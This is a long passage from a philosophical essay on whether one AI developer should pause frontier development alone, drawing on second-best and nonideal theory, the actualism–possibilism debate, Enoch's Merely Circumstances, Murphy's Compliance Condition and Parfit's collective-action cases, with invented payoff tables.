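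*Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?* (Oba 2024, *Res Publica*) argues that philosophers have become too suspicious of approximation. They can easily show that approximating an ideal doesn't necessarily lead to the best feasible option. To discredit it as a guide to policy, they would also have to show that it fails fairly often and that the failures are hard to avoid, and Oba finds little evidence for this in their examples. In one example, someone prefers red wine to white but likes a mixture of the two least, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. Oba replies that anyone who understands why people like red wine would know not to mix it with white. Similarly, if education, health and employment affect one another, policymakers can treat them as a single unit and try to improve the whole.

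Oba would judge approximating an ideal by the results of a series of reforms, not of a single step. Suppose Americans agreed that the German economic system, in which workers help to govern large companies, was ideal, but could never copy it completely. Giving workers more bargaining power would probably bring them closer in a way that mattered, whereas becoming as punctual as Germans would not. If they picked the features well, resemblance to Germany might have a correlation of about 0.7 with the quality of their institutions. Some reforms would make things worse, but the series as a whole should help. Even a harmful reform could be worthwhile if it made the ideal easier to reach or taught people more about it.

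This is a sensible defense of gradual reform, but it depends on knowing which features matter and which ones interact. The more we know about that, the more easily we can compare the options directly, and Hammerton and Patra point out that approximation is then redundant. Approximation is most useful to people who know something about the interactions but not enough to make that comparison. Oba is also writing about whole societies, and sets aside the burdens on individual agents. Over a long series of reforms, gains can offset setbacks only if each setback is small enough to recover from, and a company that gives up its lead may not recover.

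Schwarz makes a more abstract suggestion in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. Perhaps we should measure closeness by things that are valuable in themselves, such as people's wellbeing. If these goods add to value separately and more of each is always better, then the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. He may be right, but "closest" then means nearly the same as "best", because when one state has more of one good and less of another, we can't say which is closer until we know how much each good is worth. The suggestion also doesn't tell us whether to take half of a prescription or whether to pause AI development, since pills and pauses are valuable only for their effects.

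### Is ideal restraint a package?

Suppose ideal restraint for AI has three parts: every frontier developer stops, outsiders can verify that they have stopped, and safety research continues. Are these parts more like the rub and the eye drops, or like the two pills?

Part of the value of stopping doesn't depend on what others do, because a developer that isn't training or testing a new model can't cause an accident by doing so. July's cyberattack on Hugging Face is the kind of harm one company's work can cause. If all the danger were like this, each developer could manage the risks from its own models and the benefits would add up.

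Goodin discusses a similar division of labor in medicine, where each doctor is responsible for particular patients. It works less well for infectious diseases, because the best way to protect one patient is often to keep other people from catching the disease. Part of the danger from AI is like an infection in this respect, because the time a general pause is meant to provide runs out as soon as one developer builds a dangerously powerful system. If three companies stop and the fourth continues at full speed, the world may gain very little time.

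This still doesn't show that a lone pause does harm. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) gives a useful example with two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors intend to go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody will stitch, and Patch has no wound to stitch. Estlund thinks the two acts ought to happen together even though neither doctor alone has an obligation to do his part.

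In the operation, cutting without stitching makes the patient worse off, while stitching without cutting is only pointless. The second-best argument assumes that a lone pause is like the cut. If it is more like the stitching, it may waste the company's money, but it doesn't make the outcome worse, so premise 3 is false.

The table uses invented numbers for four developers to illustrate how much this matters. Each entry is the benefit to the world compared with nobody pausing. A one-year pause by one developer and a three-month pause by all four both add up to twelve months of stopped development.

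| How pauses produce benefits | One stops for a year | All four stop for three months | All four stop for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pause helps separately | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Only a joint pause helps | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Only a joint pause helps, and a lone pause gives a more dangerous rival the lead | −1 | 1 | 4 |

The full pause is worth 4 in every row, so two people can agree about ideal restraint and still disagree about whether a lone pause is good, useless or harmful. Readers can also easily mistake an argument that a lone pause is useless for an argument that it is harmful. A company that says pausing alone would achieve nothing has given a reason not to bear the cost of pausing, but to show that the world is safer if it continues, it needs evidence for the last row.

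A real pause would probably combine these effects. It would prevent the developer's own accidents for a while, but it might also let a rival get ahead. Whether it does more good than harm depends on the size of each effect.

Hammerton and Patra's strict test of closeness is also useful here. If one developer stops and the others behave exactly as before, the world is closer to ideal restraint. If the others respond by speeding up, or by hiring the idle researchers, the world is closer in one respect and further away in another, so by this test the pause doesn't bring it closer overall. Someone who wants to pause because it is a step toward the ideal therefore has to predict what rivals will do, just as someone who wants to continue does.

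If restraint is a package, the natural way to approximate it is to make the whole package smaller. In the last two rows, three months of joint restraint are better than a year of restraint by one company. Oba similarly advises treating interacting elements as a unit. But there could also be a threshold for how long restraint must last. If safety researchers needed a year with the current models to learn anything important, a three-month pause would be like the saver's $900, and the middle column would be zero.

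The other two parts of ideal restraint pose less of a problem for a developer acting alone. Time and safety research depend on each other, as Amodei's complaint about the 2023 proposals suggests, but one company can supply both by continuing its safety research while it stops building stronger models. Verification is more like Patch's stitching. Letting inspectors confirm that a company has stopped does little good or harm if its rivals would carry on regardless, but it becomes valuable if some of them would stop once they were sure the first company had.

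## Getting from partial to full compliance

A lone pause might be the first step toward a general pause, even if it initially left the world worse off. Some supporters of continuing claim the opposite, that a careful developer has to stay at the frontier now to help bring about a general pause later. Both claims concern transition, the part of nonideal theory about which steps to take now to reach a just arrangement later.

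Rawls said little about how to choose the steps. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he describes nonideal theory as the study of how a society might achieve its long-term goal or work toward it, usually gradually. *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) summarizes a 2010 article in which A. John Simmons developed the idea. On Simmons's account, a step must be morally permissible, meaning that it doesn't infringe anyone's legitimate interests too deeply. It must also be politically possible and likely to move society in the right direction. Simmons gives graver injustices priority over lesser ones.

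Simmons judges whether a step is possible and effective by its place in a strategy for ending injustice altogether, not just by its immediate result. He accepts that this may sometimes mean choosing a policy that is morally worse in the short term, because the more attractive one would permanently block progress toward that goal.

These tests don't favor either side in advance. A lone pause is at least possible, because one company can pause without waiting for a treaty. It's harder to say whether the pause would be effective, and Simmons thinks philosophers can't settle that kind of question without help from social scientists.

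### Sen, Gaus and the highest peak

Amartya Sen doubts that we need a distant goal. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that a description of perfect justice wouldn't tell us how to rank the imperfect options we have, and that we can rank them without it. An essay on openDemocracy illustrates both points with analogies. If someone thinks the Mona Lisa is the most perfect picture in the world, we still don't know whether they prefer Picasso to Van Gogh. And we can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is taller than both.

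Simmons and others have used Sen's mountain analogy against him. Climbers who want to reach the highest peak can't just walk uphill, since they may end up on top of a foothill. Gaus (2018), replying to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, gives a numerical example. A society can leave decisions about each of four areas (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy handles public goods and the market handles everything else, and the society scores 50 for justice. In the ideal, which scores 100, people vote on everything except private goods.

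Moving public goods to a vote would bring this society closer to its ideal, but might lower the score to 40, because the rich could use their money to control the result. Putting incomes under a bureaucracy might raise the score to 60, but would take the society further from the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma The Choice, and thinks it is almost certain to arise when an ideal has many parts that affect one another. If the parts were separable, so that none affected the others, a society could reach the top by making one improvement after another. The more they interact, the more rugged the landscape becomes, and a society that only makes improvements can get stuck on a lower peak.

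Gaus doesn't conclude that we should head for the ideal regardless, because we can estimate how just an arrangement close to our own would be but know much less about distant ones, including the ideal itself. He expects a society approaching its ideal to re-evaluate it drastically.

*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) used computer simulations to estimate how large each strategy's drawbacks might be. Each simulated world was a grid of 33 by 33 social states, with similar states close together and up to 19 peaks. Some agents, the improvers, always moved to the best neighboring state and stopped when no neighbor was better. Others aimed at the ideal by considering only the three neighboring states closest to it and moving to the best of those.

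When every state was reachable, all the agents who aimed at the ideal reached it, though about 17% of their steps toward it led to a worse state. Only 35% of the improvers reached the ideal, and on average the improvers stopped at 73% of its value. The researchers then blocked between 3% and 39% of the states. With those states blocked, 67% of the agents who aimed at the ideal reached it, compared with 31% of the improvers. Those who aimed at the ideal and failed ended up at about 37% of its value, compared with about 56% for the improvers who failed. About 6% of the agents who aimed at the ideal finished below where they had started, which can't happen to an improver.

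Hankins and colleagues don't conclude that either approach is better. Their model favors pursuing the ideal in some ways, since the agents know where it is and it never moves. AI developers face a further difficulty, because a company can move only itself, while each simulated agent moves its whole society.

Sen is right that a developer doesn't need a complete theory of ideal restraint. It only has to judge that a general pause would be better than the present race, and neither has to be perfect. But to choose between pausing and continuing, it has to consider more than the immediate effects of each choice.

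### How likely does success have to be?

Suppose that the present race is worth 5, a lone pause 3 and a general pause 9. If the developer considers only the next state, it should continue. But let p be the chance that a lone pause brings about a general one, and suppose for now that the race would otherwise go on as it is. The lone pause is then worth

9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p,

which is more than 5 only if p is more than one third. A failed pause loses 2 and a successful one gains 4, so pausing can be a good bet even if it will probably fail.

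This calculation assumes that a failed pause leaves the world at 3 for good and that continuing keeps it at 5. More generally, if a failed pause ends in a state worth F and continuing is worth C, the chance of success must exceed (C − F)/(9 − F). The table shows how much these assumptions matter, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Failed pause (F) | Continuing (C) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
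| Original example | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| The developer can resume with most of its lead | 4.5 | 5 | 11% |
| The developer can't catch up, and the leading rival is reckless | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| Continuing has a 30% chance of leading to a general pause | 3 | 6.2 | 53% |
| Continuing rules out a general pause, and the race gets more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 17% |

A failed pause does a developer little harm if it can tell within a few months that nobody is following, and can then resume. The harm is much greater if its researchers leave and a rival takes a lasting lead, so a developer facing that risk needs better odds that others will follow before it pauses.

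The value of continuing also depends on what it leads to. A 30% chance of a general pause later makes continuing worth 6.2, so a lone pause has to do much better to beat it. If continuing rules out a general pause, perhaps because AI research becomes too automated for anyone to stop or too easy to hide, continuing loses that extra value and the threshold returns to one third. The threshold falls further if the race is getting worse.

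Someone who gives a lone pause a 20% chance of success could reasonably support a short pause that is easy to reverse but oppose one that is hard to reverse. Two people who agree on that 20% could disagree about pausing because only one of them thinks a general pause will still be possible in two years.

These thresholds assume that the developer should maximize expected value. Hankins and colleagues question this assumption for their own simulations, asking when we should accept a lower chance of reaching the ideal in return for a better chance of fairly significant progress. A cautious developer might want better odds than one in three before risking a drop from 5 to 3. But continuing development is also risky, and a cautious developer has reason to prefer it only if its worst outcomes are less bad or less likely than those of a failed pause.

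### A lone pause as the first step

A lone pause might set an example that others follow. How likely that is depends on why they are racing. Hendrix argues that we can't judge which reforms will work without a theory of what keeps the present injustice in place, and he sketches several such theories. In one, from John Stuart Mill, the main obstacle is custom, the old ideas that people have never examined. In another, from Marx, it is the structure of the economy, and people's ideas mostly follow from that.

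One company's pause could change its rivals' minds if they race mainly because each assumes that nobody would ever stop, but it will change very little if they race because investors and customers punish any company that slows down. In that case, the pause would have to work by building support for a law that binds every company. A company that has paused has a commercial reason to want such a law and can show legislators that stopping is feasible. But it may have less money for lobbying than the rivals that carried on, and the public might feel less urgency once the most cautious company has stopped.

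A pause could also make a developer's promises more credible. Any company can say that it would stop if the others did, so its rivals learn little from hearing it. They learn more if the company gives up revenue or part of its lead. A short, reversible pause needs only a small chance of success to be worthwhile, but the company gives up so little that it may not convince anyone, and then the chance of success could be even smaller than the pause needs.

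The pauses of 2026 are encouraging but hard to interpret. One company's restraint may have prompted another's. But the companies had all seen the same incidents and rapid progress, which could have led each of them to slow down anyway.

It would be better evidence if a rival had published a schedule, delayed it after another company paused, and could show that the pause was the reason. A law whose sponsors relied on the pause to win votes would also count. If rivals brought their training runs forward or recruited the idle staff, that would count against the strategy. A developer could make the test fairer by stating before it paused what it expected its rivals to do and by when. Otherwise it could later treat almost any friendly statement from a competitor as a success. (The direct effects of the pause on risk are a separate matter.)

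### Continuing as the first step

Supporters of continuing development can argue that a company at the frontier has influence because it can advise governments and develop safety practices that others copy, and that it might lose this influence if it fell behind. To show that its influence leads toward a general pause, the company would have to identify decisions that its influence changed. Meetings with ministers are weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if a rival adopted a burdensome restriction at the company's urging, or if the company helped to pass a law that limited its own development as well as everyone else's.

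A developer might also build a lead now so that it can pause later. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for almost six months before a rival catches up. A pause may also be more useful later, for the same reason Amodei thought 2023 was too early for one.

However, a company that uses its lead to pause by itself is still making a lone pause, only later. People who plan to do this already accept that a lone pause can be worthwhile, and they disagree with those who would pause now about timing. If they also hope to bring about a general pause, the developer must still have a lead by then, it must be willing to use that lead, and the others must join in. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, continuing leads to a general pause only one time in eight. In the original example, continuing would then be worth 5.5, and a lone pause now would need a 42% chance of success instead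 of 33%.

The developer itself controls whether it is willing to use the lead, so, like Enoch's Professor Procrastinate, it can't offer its own reluctance as an excuse. It has reason to expect some reluctance, since its rivals may be just as close behind on the chosen date and it will probably have more customers to lose. A developer could show that it was serious by publishing the capability level at which it would stop and letting outsiders check when it got there. If it raised the level each time it came close, we should no longer regard its continued development as a first step.

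Hendrix takes a related warning from Michel Foucault, who saw social institutions and the knowledge people produce within them as supporting each other. Hendrix thinks this gives academic theorists reason to distrust their own political judgments. People at AI companies seem to have even better reason to distrust the conclusion that their company should carry on, since they stand to gain if it does.

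Some developers may say that they would gladly take a first step toward a general pause if one were possible, but that it will never happen. That claim also needs evidence. Wiens argues that the second-best theorem doesn't apply just because someone conjectures that people will never fulfill some part of an ideal, and he sees no evidence for pessimism about ideals in general. There may be good evidence for pessimism about AI in particular, but a developer that cites its rivals' determination to race should ask how much of it is a response to the developer's own determination to race.

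### Moral limits on the steps

Simmons's requirement that each step be permissible applies however good the goal is. A developer may not falsify its test results to frighten legislators into imposing a general pause, or sabotage a rival's data center to give everyone more time. These limits apply equally to people who want to stop AI development and people who want to continue it.

Simmons's test doesn't require every step to resemble the goal. People who want a peaceful society may still use force against a despot. Similarly, ideal restraint might forbid training a certain model, but we can't conclude from this alone that training it would be wrong as a step toward a general pause. We also have to ask what the training would do to people in the meantime. The test is of limited help here because, as Hendrix notes, neither Simmons nor Rawls says precisely how deeply a step can infringe someone's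 interests before it becomes impermissible.

Both of the proposed first steps put people at risk without their consent, and those who are harmed may not be those who benefit later. In the version of the simulation without obstacles, the agents who aimed at the ideal spent about 12% of their journey in states worse than the one they started in. If each step takes a generation, as Hankins and colleagues point out, about one generation in eight would be worse off than at the start.

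A society may be able to compensate people for a temporary loss, or change course when it sees the damage, but it can do neither after a catastrophe that kills most of its people. A developer that defends continuing as a first step therefore has to show that the step is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe, and that the public would have good reason to accept the remaining risk. Someone who defends a lone pause has to show the same about letting a rival take the lead, if the pause might lead to that.

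## Rivals' expected violations as facts and as wrongs

Whether a lone pause is a good first step depends largely on what the developer's rivals would do next. The second premise of the second-best argument lets the developer take their noncompliance as given, much as a farmer deciding when to harvest takes the weather as given. Rain can't be morally wrong, and the farmer can't stop it. Rivals' conduct might be like rain in only one of these ways.

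### "I'm not going to"

In his article *Utopophobia* (2014), which shares its title with his later book, Estlund responds to the common complaint that people will never live up to theories of justice. His answer is "I never said they would," since a theory of what people ought to do is not a forecast of what they will do. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but he denies that an act is impossible, or even difficult, because it is unlikely. For example, he could easily dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, though the chance that he will is close to zero.

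People aren't excused from a duty because they can't bring themselves to fulfill it. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who is too selfish to take his trash to the curb, though no phobia or compulsion prevents him. Bill still ought to take it. Other people then line up behind Bill with the same excuse, and none of them is excused, even if the line contains the whole human race. The same reasoning could apply to executives of AI companies. If reluctance to pause doesn't excuse one company, it still doesn't when every other company is equally reluctant, although the others' reluctance may affect what a pause would achieve.

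People also confuse what someone can do with what anyone can get them to do. In another of Estlund's examples, a school requires a teenager to arrive on time. His parents know that he will spend the morning in front of the mirror whatever they say, so they can't get him there on time. But the school's requirement applies to the boy, who could easily be on time. A developer may be right that it can't get its rivals to stop. That limits the developer's own duties, but it doesn't excuse the rivals.

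### Professor Procrastinate

Professor Procrastinate is the standard case for testing how people's own expected failures affect their duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978, eight years before Jackson and Pargetter's article. In the encyclopedia's version, a student needs comments on a paper before presenting it to a possible employer. If the professor agrees to read it and does, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then doesn't read it, the student will get no offer. The professor could read the paper, but if she agreed to, she would freely choose not to read it.

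Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists judge each option by what would happen if she took it, so they usually think she ought to decline. Both sides accept that she could do the work, but they disagree about whether it matters that she wouldn't.

Each view has uncomfortable results. Under possibilism, people can be obliged to start a plan they will abandon at the worst moment, however terrible the consequences. Possibilists often reply that the professor also has a conditional duty: if she isn't going to read the paper, she should decline. Actualism seems to let people escape their duties by having a bad character. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualists have to say that, as far as today's choice goes, he ought to kill one, even though he could easily kill nobody on either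 day.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists who try to keep some of possibilism's appeal. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, quotes their distinction between how to evaluate options and which options to compare. If we compare saying yes with saying no, the professor ought to say no. If we compare whole courses of action, she ought to say yes and then write the review. She can't do both, so this looks like a contradiction. Another post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), quotes their answer that she ought to say no only because she wouldn't write the review after saying yes. If she did say yes and write it, that reason would no longer hold, and she would have done everything she ought to do.

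Estlund reaches a similar position by treating some duties as packages of acts. The professor ought to accept and write the review, but it doesn't follow that she ought to accept. She has a duty to decline only because she is going to break the larger duty to do both.

The dispute between actualists and possibilists bears on the plan to build up a lead now and pause later. Suppose this plan is a developer's best option, pausing today is second best, and building up the lead without stopping is worst. If the developer would in fact fail to stop, an actualist would tell it to pause today, while a possibilist would tell it to carry on and then stop in time. On either view, the developer's own weakness gives it no reason to carry on in this case. But the example can be reversed. If the developer would pause now and later resume in a panic, skipping its safety tests, an actualist might prefer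 that it keep going steadily. Even then, the developer would be breaking a duty to pause and resume carefully.

### Whose noncompliance, and whose action?

Enoch agrees with Estlund about an agent's own failures but thinks this settles much less in politics than Estlund suggests, because political questions involve many agents. We need to ask whose noncompliance we are predicting and whose action we are judging. If these are different agents, as with the professor and the assistant, the first agent's expected failure is part of the second's circumstances.

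Enoch's general thesis, which he calls Merely Circumstances, is that the expected conduct of third parties bears on a person's duties in the same way as any other causal fact, and that it makes no difference in itself whether their conduct is wrong. In his example, a child is drowning in a swimming pool and a bystander can swim well enough to save the child safely. If a lifeguard is on duty, the bystander may not have to jump in. But if the bystander knows that the lifeguard won't act, the bystander must jump in. The child needs help that nobody else will give, and it doesn't matter whether the lifeguard is neglecting her duty or has fainted.

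Enoch supports the thesis with what he calls the appropriate question test. Someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley can properly ask how much suffering diverting it would cause. But there would be something wrong with a person who asked whether any of the people on the track were analytic philosophers. He thinks it would be similarly inappropriate for the bystander at the pool, who knows that the lifeguard won't jump, to ask whether the lifeguard's inaction violates a moral norm.

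By the same test, a developer deciding whether to pause should ask how fast its rivals will go and how careful they will be. Whether their executives are culpably reckless or honestly mistaken does not affect the public's danger if they will do the same things either way. The developer should still ask why they are racing, since a company that fears being overtaken may stop when others do, while one that thinks the danger is imaginary may not. Merely Circumstances allows this question because it concerns the causes of the rivals' conduct.

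The thesis partly supports the second-best argument, because it lets the careful developer plan for the rivals it actually has. But it doesn't support the idea that a company may break the rules because others broke them first. Rivals' conduct can justify continuing only if continuing would leave people safer, and an equally great natural danger would justify it just as well. Others' violations can also add to our duties, as the lifeguard's violation does. If rivals neglect safety research, for example, a careful developer may have to do more of it and share the results.

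Enoch restricts Merely Circumstances to third parties. What I am allowed to do to an attacker in self-defense may depend on whether the attack is wrong, and what the state is allowed to do to someone as punishment may depend on whether that person did wrong. He also leaves some borderline cases open. If customers avoid a shop because of one of its employees, the owner's right to fire the employee may depend on whether the customers want better service or are racists. What I am allowed to do to you while helping you defend yourself may depend on whether your attacker is in the wrong.

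When a developer considers how its next model might endanger the public, its rivals are third parties, much like the lifeguard. But if it is building the model to protect the public from its rivals' AI, its situation is closer to the case of helping someone defend themselves. If it wants to act against the rivals directly, for instance by sabotaging their data centers, Merely Circumstances doesn't apply.

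### Doing more than a fair share

Liam Murphy rejects Merely Circumstances for duties of beneficence, or doing good for others. In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposes a "Compliance Condition", which says that a principle of beneficence should not require more of people when they expect others to comply with it less. He thinks each person should promote the good as effectively as possible, but only to the extent that the principle would require if everyone complied. His book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (Murphy 2000) argues that beneficence is a collective responsibility, and that a principle like utilitarianism is unfair to those who comply with it when others don't.

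Suppose it costs $1,000 to relieve a famine and ten people each ought to give $100, but five of them give nothing. On Murphy's view, the other five still owe $100 each. On Enoch's view, they may owe $200 each, since people are still hungry, and it doesn't matter in itself whether the missing donors are selfish or have lost all their money.

Enoch thinks it would be inappropriate for a donor to ask whether someone else's small gift was a violation or the right amount for that person to give. This claim is less convincing here than in the swimming pool example. People who share a house can reasonably ask whether a housemate who isn't cleaning today is lazy or has already taken a turn, because the answer affects what is fair between them. Enoch's better reply is that more is at stake than fairness among the donors. The hungry person also has a relationship with each donor, and the donors are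 individuals as well as members of a group. Murphy told Enoch in correspondence that he thinks people have no duties of beneficence as individuals, which Enoch finds highly implausible.

Enoch also finds support in Tadros's *Permissibility in a world of wrongdoing* (2016), which examines in detail how other people's wrongdoing affects what we may do. Enoch says the paper mostly agrees with Merely Circumstances, and he considers its boat example especially convincing. He also credits it with refuting the argument from fairness, though it doesn't address the details of Murphy's version.

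*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, an article about duties to rescue, accepts part of each view. It argues that people must make up for those who don't contribute, but that the noncontributors treat them unfairly by leaving them to do it. The noncontributors therefore wrong both the people they fail to help and the people who have to do the noncontributors' share. This seems right about the famine. The donors who pay $200 have a legitimate complaint against the five who paid nothing, but it would be odd for them to respond by giving the hungry less.

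A company might appeal to Murphy because pausing alone would probably cost it more than joining a general pause, in which it wouldn't lose customers to its rivals. But the Compliance Condition concerns duties to benefit people, and a company that exposes people to a serious risk is doing more than failing to benefit them. Enoch points out that Murphy himself accepts a restricted version of Merely Circumstances outside beneficence. Murphy's view might excuse a careful developer from paying for the safety research that its rivals neglect, but it would be much harder to defend building something dangerous on the same grounds.

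### Can't and won't

People who think that rivals will never stop often say that a general pause isn't feasible. Southwood's *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction* examines two things this could mean. A demand is unattainable if people are unable to meet it. It is wildly unrealistic if there is almost no chance that they will meet it, perhaps because they won't try. On Estlund's account of ability, people are able to do something when they would be likely enough to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. Southwood compares this account to one in a 2012 paper by Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith.

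By this standard, any frontier developer can pause its own training runs, since it would very probably succeed if it tried. A rival could therefore meet a demand to pause even if it is determined to carry on. But a general pause that everyone can verify may be impossible until the tools for it exist.

Southwood grants this account of ability for the sake of argument, but he doubts that the distinction is enough for Estlund's purposes. He imagines a second Bill, so selfish that he has programmed a powerful robot to stop him if he ever tries to dispose of his trash properly. This Bill will fail if he tries, so on Estlund's account he is unable to do it. Yet if it would be too lenient to excuse the first Bill, it seems too lenient to excuse the second, who has arranged his own inability. A developer could do something similar by signing contracts that would bankrupt it if it stopped. The contracts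 would be a poor excuse for the company, but they would give its competitors good reason to expect it to keep going.

The same fact can play different roles in different agents' decisions. Rivals who can stop but won't cannot cite their unwillingness as a defense, but the careful developer still has to plan for it. Estlund himself says that a plan based on false assumptions about how others will act is unsound and sometimes dangerous.

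### Two developers who cite each other

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B. Both think a general pause would be right, and each says it would stop if the other did but that the other won't. The table uses the same invented values as before: 5 for the race, 3 for a lone pause and 9 for a general pause.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 9 | 3 |
| **A continues** | 3 | 5 |

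If both continue, each can correctly say that stopping alone would have made things worse by lowering the value from 5 to 3. But together they have produced 5 when they could have produced 9.

Parfit's rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) discusses a case with this structure, taken from the philosopher Donald Regan. Parfit assumes act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. He says that your conduct is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do. He therefore thinks it coherent to say that each of us acts rightly while we together act wrongly, just as several people can each be weak but together be strong.

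Parfit thinks that, in practice, two people who both want the best outcome and know they are in this situation will easily find it, because each will expect the other to aim for it. They don't need to be confident that the other will. If A thinks there is a chance q that B will stop, whatever A does, then stopping is worth 9q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 6q, and continuing is worth 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q. Stopping is better whenever q is more than one quarter.

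Real developers may find it harder to stop, because each tends to think of itself as the careful one. Suppose A believes the world would be worth 7 if B stopped and A were alone at the frontier. Continuing is then worth 5 + 2q, and A should stop only if q is more than one half. If B thinks as highly of itself, it will apply the same threshold to A. With q at 40%, both would have stopped in the original example, but now both continue.

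If a lone pause would be useless but harmless, both of the 3s in the table become 5s. Parfit compares this to standing in a flat valley, where neither person can reach higher ground by moving alone. Stopping is then worth 5 + 4q and continuing is worth 5, so stopping is better if there is any chance that the other will stop.

### A forecast that helps to come true

Parfit also considers how two well-meaning people could end up with the worse outcome. A credible joker might tell each that the other will choose it. Given the evidence, each would then be right to do the same, and Parfit would blame the joker, not their moral theory.

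AI developers can mislead each other without anyone intending to. Suppose A announces that B will never stop and plans its spending on that assumption. B sees the plans, concludes that A won't stop, and makes similar plans, which A then cites as proof that it was right. Both forecasts are accurate, and each company may have reasoned well from what it could see, but each helped produce the evidence the other relied on.

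*Merely Circumstances* says A should treat B's conduct as a causal fact, but the causal facts include how B would respond to A. Let r be the chance that B stops if A stops, and s the chance that B stops if A continues. On the original values, stopping is worth 3 + 6r and continuing is worth 5 − 2s, so stopping is better if 3r + s is more than 1. If both chances are 10%, stopping is worth 3.6 and continuing 4.8. But if A's stopping would raise the chance that B stops from 10% to 40%, stopping is worth 5.4 and continuing is still worth 4.8.

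As long as A continues, its forecast that B has only a 10% chance of stopping will look accurate in both cases. Watching B carry on during a race gives A evidence about s, but only limited evidence about r. Actualists have the same reason to care about r, since they judge stopping by what would happen if A stopped. A's pause could also make B more likely to continue by giving it a chance to take the lead, in which case stopping would be even worse than A's forecast suggests. A developer that wants to treat its rivals' conduct as fixed therefore needs evidence about how they respond to restraint.

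### Is "the industry" an agent?

If the developers together form a single agent, "the industry is not going to pause" sounds like the professor's excuse. If they don't, it is closer to the assistant's prediction about the professor. Enoch calls agents "entangled" when one is part of another, as I am part of "we". What I will do is one of the group's circumstances, but if I cite my own refusal as a reason for the group not to act, I am close to saying that I won't act. Enoch doubts that philosophers can say anything both general and informative about such cases, except that the questions about each agent should be kept separate.

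A company has a board and managers who can make decisions in its name. The frontier AI industry has no such procedure, and companies don't create one by endorsing the same goal, as the four biggest labs did in September. They would come closer to forming an agent if they set up a body that could decide on a pause and bind them to it. Parfit thinks that even in groups with such a body, only individuals really make decisions and can deserve blame.

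Estlund's idea of a plural requirement offers a way to criticize what the developers do without treating them as one agent. With two developers, each would have a duty to stop if the other did, and it ought to be the case that both stop. If both continue, neither has broken a duty, but things are still not as they ought to be. Enoch has a similar example in which two employees agree to complain about an abusive boss, and perhaps neither has a duty to come forward unless the other does.

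Southwood objects that Estlund's definition includes too much. It would still apply to the two doctors, Slice and Patch, if neither had ever learned to do his part of the operation, but it doesn't seem right to say that such doctors ought to save the patient. The definition may need a further condition, but it shows how one developer, A, could change the moral position of another, B. While both continue, B can point out that A hasn't stopped, but once A stops, B loses that excuse and has a duty of its own.

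Even if the industry isn't an agent, a company that is one of four in the industry is partly predicting its own conduct when it says that the industry will not pause. It is entitled to cite only what it expects the other three to do.

### Planning around a wrong without accepting it

Governments often take wrongdoing as given. In one of Enoch's examples, the best speed limit would be 110 kilometers per hour if everybody obeyed it, but drivers tend to go about 10% over the limit, so it may be better to set it at 100. A government that does this relies on its citizens to break the law, and it can still fine them for speeding.

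A harder case is whether universities should treat mothers differently from fathers when awarding permanent posts, given that women often do an unfair share of the work at home. Enoch sees good reason to design the rules around the facts as they are, but also good reason not to make an unfair division of labor look legitimate, and he thinks no general formula resolves the conflict. But he restricts Merely Circumstances to actions, so the wrongness of other people's conduct can still affect our attitudes to them. A developer can therefore assume in its plans that its rivals will carry on and still condemn them for it.

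A developer will find it harder to condemn its rivals if it is doing the same thing for the same reason. If developer A may continue because developer B will, then B may continue because A will, and A can't blame B simply for continuing. G. A. Cohen's interpersonal test concerns a related problem, whether an argument still works as a justification when made by the people whose conduct it cites. A can still criticize B for skipping safety tests that A carries out, for hiding incidents, or for refusing to discuss a joint pause. If A thinks it was forced to race while B chose to, it needs evidence of a difference between them.

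Condemnation can also come with advice about what to do instead. Southwood suggests telling Bill that he ought to dispose of his trash properly, but that if he isn't going to, he should at least pay someone to clean up from time to time. A developer could tell a rival that it ought to stop and that, if it won't, it should at least let outsiders inspect its safety work. The rival could fairly give the developer the same advice.

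A developer may influence how many violations occur by what it says and does about them. Enoch notes that treating wrongdoing as a mere background fact may encourage more of it, and that we may sometimes get better conduct by acting as if we expected it. If careful developers relax their rules whenever a rival breaks one, the rival faces no penalty for breaking it. But if they will pause whatever the rival does, the rival may see no need to restrain itself. An offer to stop if the rival does too, with a way for each to check on the other, avoids both problems, though it works only if the rival believes it.

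## "Others will build it anyway"

A developer that doubts its rivals would agree to joint restraint often defends building AI by saying that others will build it anyway. The chief executives who suggested in February 2026 that no company could slow down alone presumably expected their competitors to keep building, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states will.

A researcher at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center, writing in Fast Company Middle East, says it is misleading to claim that AI is inevitable. The claim belongs to an old tradition of technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started working on it. But a developer can argue that others will build AI anyway without being a determinist. It only has to believe that its particular rivals will carry on for the next few years.

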